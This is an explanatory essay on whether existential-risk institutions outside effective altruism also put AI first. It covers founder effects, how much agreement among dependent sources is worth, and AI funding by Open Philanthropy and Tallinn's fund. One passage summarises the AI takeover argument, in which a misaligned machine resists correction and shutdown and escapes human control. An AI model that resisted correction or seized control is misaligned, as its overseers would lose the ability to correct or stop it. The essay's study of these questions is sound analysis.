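# Existential-risk institutions outside effective altruism: do they also put AI first?

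## What is a founder effect, and which institutions are being compared?

Existential risk studies is a small field of research and philanthropy concerned with events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The dangers usually listed include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). Novelists and scientists worried about such dangers long before the field existed. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date the field's start to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford three years later.

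Much of the field's money, and many of its people, have since come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Its funders and institutes treat AI as the leading threat to human survival. They most fear AI takeover, a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control and seize power. Perhaps anyone who examines the evidence closely reaches the same ranking, or perhaps a few founders held the view first and passed it on to the people they hired and funded. Institutions that began outside the movement should help decide between these explanations, but their independent origins need to be checked first.

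### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Most of the field uses Bostrom's definition or something close to it. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential. The second part covers disasters that leave survivors, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

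Global catastrophic risk is the looser term. It means a risk of serious harm to humanity worldwide, including disasters that most people would survive. There is no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* mentions another, death or serious harm to more than 10 percent of humanity, which is about eighty times as many people.

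A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, would have roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War. With the injured and the hungry added, it would easily exceed either threshold. But it would be an existential catastrophe only if something stopped the more than seven billion survivors and all their descendants from rebuilding. Bostrom expects that civilisation would eventually recover even from a complete collapse, unless somebody can explain why it wouldn't. Some existential risk remains because, although ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, he expects it to leave the world much less able to handle the next threat.

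Bostrom justifies drawing the line there with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 percent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. People who agree with him will care most about disasters that could kill everyone, while people who disagree will care about whatever might kill the most people soon. The two groups could accept all the same facts about warheads and still rank the dangers differently.

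The labels don't show which of these groups someone belongs to. Open Philanthropy, the largest effective-altruist funder, has used "global catastrophic risks" for anything bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, even a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards. The Global Challenges Foundation instead defines these risks by death toll.

Critics also dispute Bostrom's own definition, because it depends on a view of what humanity is for. Bostrom measures lost potential against "technological maturity", a state of near-maximal control over nature. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that, by this standard, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology. I suspect few people outside the field would call that a catastrophe.

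### Effective altruism, longtermism and the rationalist community

Effective altruism took shape between about 2009 and 2011. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019), written by one of its founders, defines it as the use of evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and the attempt to act on the answer. In 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord, both Oxford philosophers, helped to start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. The name "effective altruism" dates from 3 December 2011, when seventeen people chose it for a new umbrella organisation. The movement focused first on poverty and disease, then added farm animals and the far future as members argued over what did the most good.

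Effective altruists compare causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one is. As a result, an institution's *ranking*, its judgement of which risk is greatest, can differ from its *portfolio*, the way it divides its money, staff or publications. Outsiders tend to confuse the two. Beard and Torres note that effective altruists who favour work on AI don't necessarily think it the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. They may only think that their resources achieve more there than in climate change or nuclear security. So a portfolio full of AI grants is weaker evidence than it seems that an institution ranks AI as the greatest risk.

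Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill proposed the word in 2017, though the argument is older. In *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by both critics and supporters, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) distinguish it from ordinary long-range planning, which looks ahead decades or perhaps a century rather than thousands or even millions of years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time can live on Earth for a billion years, and each life lasts about a century, the future holds 10^16 lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth a hundred million lives on average. This is a reason to work on any risk that could end humanity's future, not AI in particular, and longtermists still have to work out which risks those are.

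The rationalist community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, and LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Members of the community try to improve their reasoning, often using probability theory, and they argued early on that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Beard and Torres place the early Yudkowsky among the optimists who wanted to help bring about an explosion of machine intelligence. They also find Yudkowsky's ideas in the passage of Bostrom's 2002 paper that warns of a superintelligence with badly chosen goals.

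These dates complicate the view that effective altruists taught the field to fear AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both working on AI risk years before the movement had a name, and most of the field's first generation later joined the movement. If there is a founder effect, it may have begun with these earlier researchers, and effective altruism may be one of the groups that inherited their concern about AI.

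### Founder effects in genes and in institutions

The term "founder effect" comes from population genetics. When a few individuals leave a large population and start a new one, they take only a small sample of its genes with them, and small samples are often unrepresentative. Suppose one in a thousand copies of a gene is of a rare type. Twenty settlers, with two copies each, carry forty. About 96 times in 100, none of the forty is rare, and the colony starts without the type. Otherwise, at least one in forty is rare, which makes the type at least twenty-five times as common as it was at home. If the colony then grows fast and takes in few newcomers, the descendants keep roughly the same frequency for generations.

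The Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, are the textbook case of a founder effect. Ellis–van Creveld syndrome, a form of dwarfism with extra fingers, is very rare elsewhere but occurs in about one in 200 births there. Geneticists trace it to a single couple who arrived in 1744. The gene is common because it was present among the founders, not because anything about Pennsylvania favours it.

In an institution, a founder effect is a lasting trait that comes from who started it rather than from its circumstances. The term comes from genetics, but institutions pass on beliefs and habits instead of genes. Founders hire people who share their worries, those people choose what newcomers read, and donors who liked the first results pay for more. An institution's *lineage* is the founders, staff, money and core texts through which it received its ideas.

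The analogy is loose in places. Researchers can change their minds after reading a counterargument, but people can't change the genes they inherit. Founders also aren't a random sample. Bostrom, for example, set up an institute on the future of humanity because he already had views about it. And a belief passed down from a founder may be true.

A founder effect would make it misleading to count how many institutions agree. Suppose five institutes all put AI first. That amounts to five judgements if each reached the view separately, but it is closer to one if all five took it from one teacher and never seriously reconsidered it.

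### The eight institutions

The comparison rests mainly on eight bodies, listed here roughly from the nearest to effective altruism to the furthest from it.

| Institution | Year | Founders | Place | Main early funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 2014, out of an earlier GiveWell project | Holden Karnofsky, Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna | San Francisco | Moskovitz and Tuna |
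| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 (closed 2024) | Nick Bostrom | Oxford | James Martin, through the Oxford school named after him |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins | United States, now Berkeley | The Atkinses, later Peter Thiel |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others | Boston area | Tallinn, Elon Musk |
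| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Cambridge, England | Tallinn, Templeton World Charity Foundation |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | 2011 | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | United States | Individual donors and small grants |
| Global Challenges Foundation | 2012 | László Szombatfalvy | Stockholm | Szombatfalvy |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | 1945 | Manhattan Project scientists | Chicago | Supporters at the University of Chicago, readers |

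GiveWell is a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded in 2007. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and is married to Tuna. Szombatfalvy was a Swedish financier. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, is listed as both a founder and a funder of the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, so the two institutions are not fully separate.

The Bulletin has the clearest origins. According to *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb in Chicago published its first issue four months after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Their supporters included Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago. Two years later they put the Doomsday Clock on the cover, with the time left until midnight representing the distance from catastrophe. Bronson has run the Bulletin, so this is partly an in-house history, but the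 dates are not disputed.

### Four measures of distance

Institutions can be more or less outside effective altruism. By any test, Open Philanthropy is inside it and the Bulletin was outside it in 1945, more than sixty years before the movement began. For institutions in between, it helps to look at founders, funding, staff and core texts separately, because an institution often has ties to the movement in some of these ways but not others.

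One way to classify an institution is by whether its founders belonged to effective altruism or the rationalist community when they started it. MacAskill gives a little hard evidence by listing the organisations and people who formally endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of the movement. The Future of Life Institute signed as an organisation, while Karnofsky, Ord and Nate Soares of MIRI signed only as individuals. CSER and GCRI are not on the list. This is suggestive, but people can share a movement's priorities without signing anything. The measure also becomes outdated as founders leave.

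One measure of a founder effect is how much **money** came from donors in the movement, how early it came, and whether the institution could have managed without it. Beard and Torres say that effective-altruist resources helped to found both CSER and the Future of Life Institute. CSER also had a grant from Templeton, a charity with quite different interests. Cremer and Kemp add that Bostrom's outlook seems to appeal to the main funders, and give Karnofsky's essays as their example. Such donors can influence research without ever dictating a topic, because applicants can see which proposals succeed.

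**Staff.** An institution founded by people outside effective altruism may still hire effective altruists. Beard and Torres, whose history runs to 2020, thought that a large portion of existential risk scholars, maybe a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. They give no count, and neither is a neutral observer, since Beard has worked at CSER and Torres is among longtermism's fiercest critics. There is better evidence of how people came to the field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, traces how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A young researcher could pick up all of these ideas that way before applying to any institution.

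An institution's **core texts** are the works whose definitions and arguments it starts from. Cremer and Kemp count 1,046 citations to Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together, and find that the few rival frameworks attract far less notice. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) uses a more systematic method. It collects 3,437 documents that use either risk term and treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. To keep famous works from dominating the result, it divides the weight of each shared reference by the number of times the whole collection cites it. This works well for sorting a literature into topics, but it makes shared intellectual origins harder to trace, because founding texts tend to be widely cited and so count for less. The method also can't distinguish papers that cite Bostrom in agreement from those that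 cite him to criticize.

The measures give very different results for the Global Challenges Foundation. A Swedish financier with no background in effective altruism started it in Stockholm with private money. But it produced its 2016 annual report jointly with the Global Priorities Project, an effective-altruist group whose researchers wrote the report and defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills about a tenth of the world's population.

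## What would each explanation lead us to expect?

The Global Challenges Foundation isn't the only institution with mixed origins, so sorting the institutions into insiders and outsiders won't explain why they work on AI. There are four plausible explanations. To tell them apart, it helps to know when each institution turned to AI, who funded it then and which danger it was studying.

### Four explanations

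The simplest explanation is shared evidence, meaning that AI is dangerous and people who look into it notice. If so, groups with no ties to one another should move towards AI at about the time the evidence arrives. In 2018, OpenAI made the breakthroughs that led to its GPT language models, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. An institution that ignored AI in 2010 and gave it half its staff once such models worked well would fit this explanation, but MIRI, which has existed since 2000, would not.

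Evidence can include arguments, though, and the argument for worrying about AI is old. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Anyone could have found that persuasive decades before machines were capable enough to worry about. But if the argument was open to everyone and persuaded mainly people who knew each other, shared evidence can't be the full explanation.

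A shared origin would explain that pattern. On this view, institutions emphasise AI because they took the idea from the circle around Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The emphasis should therefore be strongest where members of that circle founded the institution, weaker where they only supplied money or staff, and weakest where nobody had contact with them. Effective altruists have raised this possibility themselves, using existential risk as an example of a founder effect in *Is founder effects EA jargon*, a discussion on their forum.

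The field's social habits make this kind of inheritance easy. Transformer describes how researchers worried about AI built their own intellectual world outside the universities. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, with a risk of monoculture. But people's beliefs could also affect how close they are to the circle. People who already fear AI will apply for jobs at institutes that share the fear, and this would produce the same gradient. It therefore matters whether the contact came before the belief or after it.

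Selection by funders could shift the field toward AI without anyone changing their mind. If it is at work, an institute's topics should follow its grants, with more AI papers after an AI grant and fewer when the money ends. Funders also affect which institutes survive. If two of ten institutes work on AI, and donors support those two and two others while the remaining six close, AI institutes go from 20 percent of the field to 50 percent. This selection is hard to detect afterwards, because institutes that closed early leave few records.

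The last explanation is that the groups are answering different questions. If so, those that ask what could cause extinction should name AI, while those that ask what could cause a global catastrophe should name other risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives nuclear war a 10 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity this century and a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction, and gives AI 5 percent and 1 percent. The researcher would rank nuclear war first as a catastrophic risk and AI first as an extinction risk. The cleanest test is to ask the same people both questions, as some forecasting tournaments have done.

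More than one of these explanations can hold for the same institution, and one can contribute to another. A group may ask about extinction because of Bostrom's influence, in which case the "different questions" explanation is partly shared origin, acting indirectly. Evidence and money can also arrive together. If an institute hires its first AI researcher just after a breakthrough, with a new grant from a donor impressed by the same breakthrough, we can learn very little from the hire about whether the evidence or the money mattered.

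### How much is agreement worth?

People often cite agreement among institutions as an argument that AI deserves its top ranking. A simple illustrative calculation shows how much weaker that argument becomes if the institutions copied one another.

Suppose someone gives even odds that AI is the greatest threat to human survival, and four institutions then endorse that claim. Each had a two-thirds chance of endorsing it if it is true and a one-third chance if it is false. If the four judged independently, each endorsement doubles the odds, which reach 16 to 1, or about 94 percent confidence. If three of them copied the fourth, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67 percent, and would stay there if forty more institutions copied it too.

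*Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman's paper on how novices can choose between rival experts, proves the point about copying. A guru's blind follower will agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement is no evidence that the guru is right. Followers who sometimes disagree can be just as uninformative. If a new institute adopts its founder's ranking 80 percent of the time whether or not the founder is right, its agreement adds no evidence. The same is true at 40 percent. Agreement supports the founder's ranking only if it is more likely when the founder is right. If an institute agrees 80 percent of the time when the founder is right and 40 percent when the founder is wrong, its agreement again doubles the odds that the founder is right.

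Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can deserve this extra weight. It can be formed independently of the first, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or it can come from critically examining the first, as when someone hears an expert's reasons, thinks of objections the expert never considered, and finds that the objections fail. The second way matters a lot in a field where so many people have read Bostrom. A researcher who learned about AI risk from Bostrom can still add to the evidence by seriously trying to refute his argument.

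Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general and that the formal proof needs an illegitimate assumption. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people rarely copy without thinking. If a student copies a classmate's exam answer after checking that the classmate is good at logic, the copied answer is some evidence that the classmate is reliable. Barnett grants much of this in *Belief Dependence* but still defends discounting. If we could have predicted the agreement with certainty beforehand, Barnett argues, the shared belief of twenty people is no more evidence than the belief of one.

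Barnett also shows that opinions can be dependent when nobody has copied anybody. In Barnett's example, one woman judges a chicken's sex from its head movements, millions of people judge it from its strut, and each method is right 90 percent of the time. If she says the chicken is female and the millions say male, the odds are even, because the millions are all using the same method and will be wrong together when it fails. The opinions of institutions that have never met could be dependent in the same way, if each institution multiplies a guessed chance of extinction by the enormous number of future lives.

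Real institutions usually fall somewhere between copying and independence, and statisticians have a formula for that. Take n judgements, each with variance v, a measure of how widely they scatter, and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of their average is v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets out. The average of m independent judgements has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgements that the group is worth, its effective sample size:

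m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Four bodies correlated at r = 0.5, another invented figure, count as 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent bodies. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand-member committee with a correlation of only 0.1 counts as about ten independent voters. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits for expert advice in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low".

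Experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects figures of 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modelling. It also describes a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time*, all given the same five pieces of information, forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. Their average correlation was 0.60, so by the formula they were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove a founder effect, because people who study the same evidence will be correlated too. Agreement based on shared evidence is also less reassuring than it seems, because misleading evidence will mislead everyone who relies on it.

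Under this formula, a few remote institutions are worth more attention than many close ones. Adding a fifth body correlated at 0.5 with the other four raises the total from 1.6 to 1.67, while adding a wholly independent one, properly weighted, raises it to 2.6.

The formula behind the 1.6 measures how much an average scatters, so the 1.6 shouldn't be read as 1.6 doublings of the odds. *The Phases of Hierarchy* gives a simple case in which the formula doesn't limit what a majority can reveal. With probability r everyone copies one signal, and otherwise everyone judges alone. If r = 0.5 and all four institutions endorse the claim, the odds rise only to 2.5 to 1, because copying would also produce unanimity. If three endorse it and one rejects it, they can't have been copying, and the odds rise further, to 4 to 1. Copying among real institutions isn't all-or-nothing, but some disagreement would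 still be a good sign that they had thought for themselves.

### Galton's problem

Anthropologists met the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs in 350 cultures. Certain customs went together with greater social complexity, and Tylor concluded that societies pass through a general sequence of stages. Francis Galton objected that the societies might not be separate cases, since some could have inherited their customs from a common ancestor and others could have borrowed them from neighbours. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) report in *Parasites and politics* that Galton called traits from a common source "duplicate copies" of the original.

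Naroll's *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem* calls an association "functional" if one trait tends to produce the other and "historical" if the traits merely spread together, and it allows for mixtures of the two. An association between careful study of existential risk and putting AI first would be functional if studying the evidence carefully leads institutions to put AI first, and historical if the institutions descend from the same few people, who happened to care about both.

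Ignoring the problem can produce impressive but false results. Bromham and colleagues re-examined claims that countries with more parasites develop different cultures because people exposed to disease avoid strangers and enforce conformity. When they controlled for shared ancestry and distance in data on 50 countries, the links between parasites and authoritarianism, democracy and language diversity became weak or disappeared. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated pairs of traits that had no effect on each other. When both traits clustered strongly by geography, an ordinary analysis found a false link up to 77 percent of the time, compared with the expected 5 percent. Half of the twelve published correlations they reanalysed were compatible with no association.

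One remedy is to compare only distant cases. Anthropologists compiled a standard sample of 186 cultures, chosen to avoid close relatives. This helps, but Bromham and colleagues cite analyses in which about half of the sample's variables still cluster by ancestry or location. They also argue that because cultures can change quickly, we should test whether related cultures still resemble each other rather than assume they don't. The same reasoning applies to researchers, who can change their minds but may not have done so.

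Eight institutions are far too few for these statistical corrections. But while anthropologists often have to guess at ancestry from languages and maps, existential-risk institutions have founding dates, staff lists and published grants, so researchers can trace case by case who met whom, and when.

### Where the comparison could mislead

Most of the available evidence concerns portfolios, and a funder's portfolio can differ greatly from its ranking of risks simply because some risks are more neglected than others. Suppose a funder puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 4 percent from climate change and 1 percent from AI, and the world already spends 10 billion dollars a year on climate change and 10 million on AI. Suppose also that increasing a field's budget by some fraction removes the same fraction of its risk. An extra million dollars would then remove one ten-thousandth of the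 climate risk or one tenth of the AI risk, and the AI reduction would be 250 times as large in absolute terms. The funder should therefore put the million into AI, even though it ranks climate change as four times as dangerous. These figures are invented, and real returns would be less regular.

An institute's skills can also make its portfolio differ from its ranking of risks. One staffed by volcanologists may think AI the greater danger and still study volcanoes, because its people have little to contribute on software. A portfolio can also change while the ranking stays the same. If funding for AI safety grows quickly, a funder who favors neglected problems should begin moving money elsewhere, and a count of its grants would wrongly suggest that it had become less concerned about AI. The best evidence of a ranking is an explicit statement of it, such as a published list or a set of probabilities.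 Counts of papers and grants are better evidence of funders' influence, because funders directly affect the portfolio.

Outsiders are not a neutral baseline for judging insiders, because they have founder effects too. People who built the atomic bomb started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and it would be no surprise if they and their successors put nuclear war first. An institute founded by astronomers would probably worry about asteroids. This is a reason not to treat an outsider's silence about AI as independent evidence that AI is a minor threat. Barnett's test applies to outsiders as well as insiders. If we could have predicted an institution's ranking from its founders alone, learning the ranking tells us little. We learn more when an institution departs from its founders' concerns, for instance if a body created by nuclear physicists came to rank AI above nuclear war, or one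 created to study AI decided that pandemics were worse.

Finally, even conclusive evidence of a founder effect wouldn't show that the founders were wrong. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. In the example of the four institutions, copying makes the odds 2 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. That is still above the 1 to 1 where they started, because the original endorsement counts as evidence even though the copies add none. People who can judge Bostrom's arguments directly don't need to know how many institutes agree with them. The number matters mostly to people who can't, including many of the donors, officials and journalists who have to decide how seriously to take the danger.

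## How much do effective-altruist funders and institutes give to AI?

Effective-altruist funders now give far more for work on AI than for work on any other threat to humanity's survival. The largest of them, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and expected to commit over a billion dollars to AI in 2026. In 2014 it ranked AI third among the risks it might work on, behind pandemics and attempts to engineer the climate. It published its reasoning along the way, so we can check why its ranking changed.

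### Why the movement puts AI first

The argument for putting AI first came from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky's MIRI. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a volume on global catastrophic risks, for which Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI. In a 2013 passage quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), Bostrom still grouped machine intelligence with advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology as technologies that seem to carry significant existential risks. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* was about AI alone.

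The rough argument is that a machine that could outperform people at most intellectual work could also outperform them at designing better machines, so its lead might grow quickly. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. If the builders got its goals slightly wrong, it would therefore have reason to resist correction, and they might not get a second try. People dispute every step. But if the steps hold, AI differs from nuclear war in the way that matters most under Bostrom's definition, because any survivors of an AI catastrophe wouldn't be in charge of rebuilding.

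Effective altruists judged AI by their usual three criteria. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 essay that announced Open Philanthropy's change of priorities, Karnofsky wrote that AI offered "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability". Neglectedness was the easiest to show. Open Philanthropy had found in 2014 that the groups working on catastrophic risk in general together spent a few million dollars a year. The two largest, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, had about $1.1 million each, so a donor looking for specialists would soon meet people who worried about AI.

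The case for funding work on global catastrophic risks was weakest on tractability. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) conceded that humanity has little experience with such threats and that a donor would struggle to know whether the money was helping.

The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, who was working at Bostrom's institute. Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. "Unaligned" AI means AI whose goals conflict with humanity's.

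| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
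| Nearby stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size could close the gap between AI and engineered pandemics, but not the hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war. Ord has said he got the AI figure by multiplying two guesses. He put the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century at about one in two, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at about one in five. If either guess is double what it should be, the AI risk is 1 in 20, which is still the highest. Nuclear war ranks low because Ord expects that some people would survive and could rebuild, not because he thinks war is so unlikely.

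Ord helped start effective altruism and wrote the book at the institute that had done the most to develop the case for AI risk. So the table is good evidence of what the movement believes, but only weak evidence that anyone independently checked Bostrom's reasoning and agreed.

### How Open Philanthropy changed its mind

In February 2014 Open Philanthropy published a "shallow investigation" (its term for a brief look before deciding whether to do more) of catastrophic risks. By then it had looked separately at climate change, asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, biosecurity and atomically precise manufacturing. It had not looked separately at AI, though it mentioned intelligent machines as a conceivable threat. The investigation consisted mainly of conversations with Carl Shulman of Bostrom's institute and Seth Baum of GCRI.

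A few months later Berger, who worked for the same funder, ranked the candidates. Berger set aside natural risks first, partly because humans have survived for about 300,000 years. If they had faced a 10 percent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of lasting that long would have been only about 4 percent (0.9^30). Berger noted that this reasoning is questionable because only survivors can make the calculation, but the estimates for asteroids and volcanoes were also low.

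Biosecurity came first because the danger was credible and foundations spent almost nothing on it, although the US government spent about $5 billion in 2012. Research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) came second. AI came third, and Berger guessed that it would get less money than the other two. Most academic AI researchers did not see powerful autonomous machines as a serious risk, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. Karnofsky disagreed in a note added to the post. He thought the stakes were large enough to justify work on AI even if that work had a low chance of making a difference.

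The funder that would come to dominate the field left nuclear weapons off its list for a different reason. Berger thought they could do as much extreme harm as the three leading candidates, but other philanthropists already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on the issue.

A conference then changed Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The funder had planned to ask mainstream computer scientists about Bostrom's arguments, but paused when it heard that the Future of Life Institute was organising a meeting on the subject, and sent two people to attend. Open Philanthropy (2015) called the result "a major update". Afterwards, a wide range of experts signed an open letter accepting that AI carried real risks and that useful research could start now, and Elon Musk committed 10 million dollars to such research. Biosecurity still ranked first, and AI joined geoengineering and solar storms in the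 second tier, partly because it was unclear what gaps Musk's money would leave.

A year later, Open Philanthropy raised AI to a major priority for 2016. It assigned Daniel Dewey to AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead each gave it a large part of their time. Open Philanthropy had hired Beckstead directly from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dewey had also worked.

Two of the four explanations fit this history about equally well. The funder first deferred to sceptical experts, then looked for better expert opinion and changed its position when it found some, as people who follow evidence should. But the Future of Life Institute, which convened the later experts, had Tallinn among its founders. GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew, had also been in touch with both Tallinn and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, since 2011, partly because GiveWell's readers kept expressing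 interest in MIRI. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier review with the same title as Karnofsky's essay, records those conversations.

In 2012, though, Karnofsky published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute and declined to recommend it to donors. By Goldman's standard, his later acceptance of much of the conclusion of an argument he had attacked is some evidence for that argument. It is weaker evidence than a stranger's agreement would be, because Karnofsky had spent five years talking to the people who made the argument.

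### What Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn pay for

The sums have since grown sharply. Coefficient Giving committed 168 million dollars to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and 351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed 352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, 160 million dollars, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Biosecurity received 30 million in 2024, 65 million in 2025 and more than 150 million in 2026 by the time of that update.

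Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving for 2025 at over a billion dollars, so about a third went to AI. Much of the rest went to causes such as global health and farm animals. AI received 84 percent of the money for AI and biosecurity combined. The funder has no separate programme for nuclear war, although it has paid for some research on nuclear winter.

If returns work as in the earlier example of climate change and AI, the world's spending should be split in proportion to the risks. By Ord's estimates, that means three dollars for AI to every one for engineered pandemics. Coefficient Giving's split in 2025 was more than five to one, but this doesn't show that it gave too much to AI, because governments spend billions on biosecurity. On these assumptions, the biosecurity grants need a special defence, not the AI grants. Berger had offered one in 2014,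 arguing that a small amount of private money might influence how governments spend a much larger amount.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more concentrated. It distributes Tallinn's money through a panel of "recommenders", who each estimate the value of giving successive dollars to each applicant. Tallinn specifies how far to defer to each recommender, software combines the answers, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The 2025 round totaled 34.33 million dollars, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund doesn't label its grants by topic, so a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum sorted the 89 grantees by hand for *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

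By that count, AI received $29.4 million, or 86 percent of the total. Biosecurity received $2.6 million, a little over 7 percent, and all other catastrophic risks together received $161,000, less than half of one percent. The remaining 6 percent went to other areas, including longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

Each figure is the midpoint of a range. The minimum counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on the topic, and the maximum adds the full grants to every other organisation that works on it at all. For biosecurity, the minimum is the 2.25 million granted to SecureBio and SecureDNA, and the maximum adds the 625,000 granted to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Panoplia Laboratories. For AI, the range is 82 to 89 percent, so the uncertain cases make little difference to the figure.

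About $9.7 million of the round was in matching pledges, which grantees would receive only if they raised money elsewhere. The system also favours projects that one recommender loves over projects that all of them mildly like. "AI" here includes more than AI takeover. A separate panel on fairness recommended money for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell and for the AI & Democracy Foundation, whose concerns a critic of existential-risk research might well share.

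Shared background could most easily influence the grants through the choice of recommenders. Two of the six people on the main panel, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. MIRI was among the largest recipients, with 1.6 million dollars, but the main panel recommended only 46,000 dollars of that. Nearly all of it came from the panel on freedom, where neither of them sat. So there's no sign that they steered money to their own institute, though a panel chosen this way was unlikely to consider AI a minor problem.

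Tallinn's fund may be broadening a little. Its plans for 2026 included separate themed rounds on climate change and animal welfare, according to Granted AI's directory entry *SFF-2025 S-Process Grant Round*, which gives the 2026 deadlines despite its title. Granted AI reports that each themed round had 2 to 4 million dollars, while the fund expected to give 20 to 40 million.

### Where nuclear war still gets money

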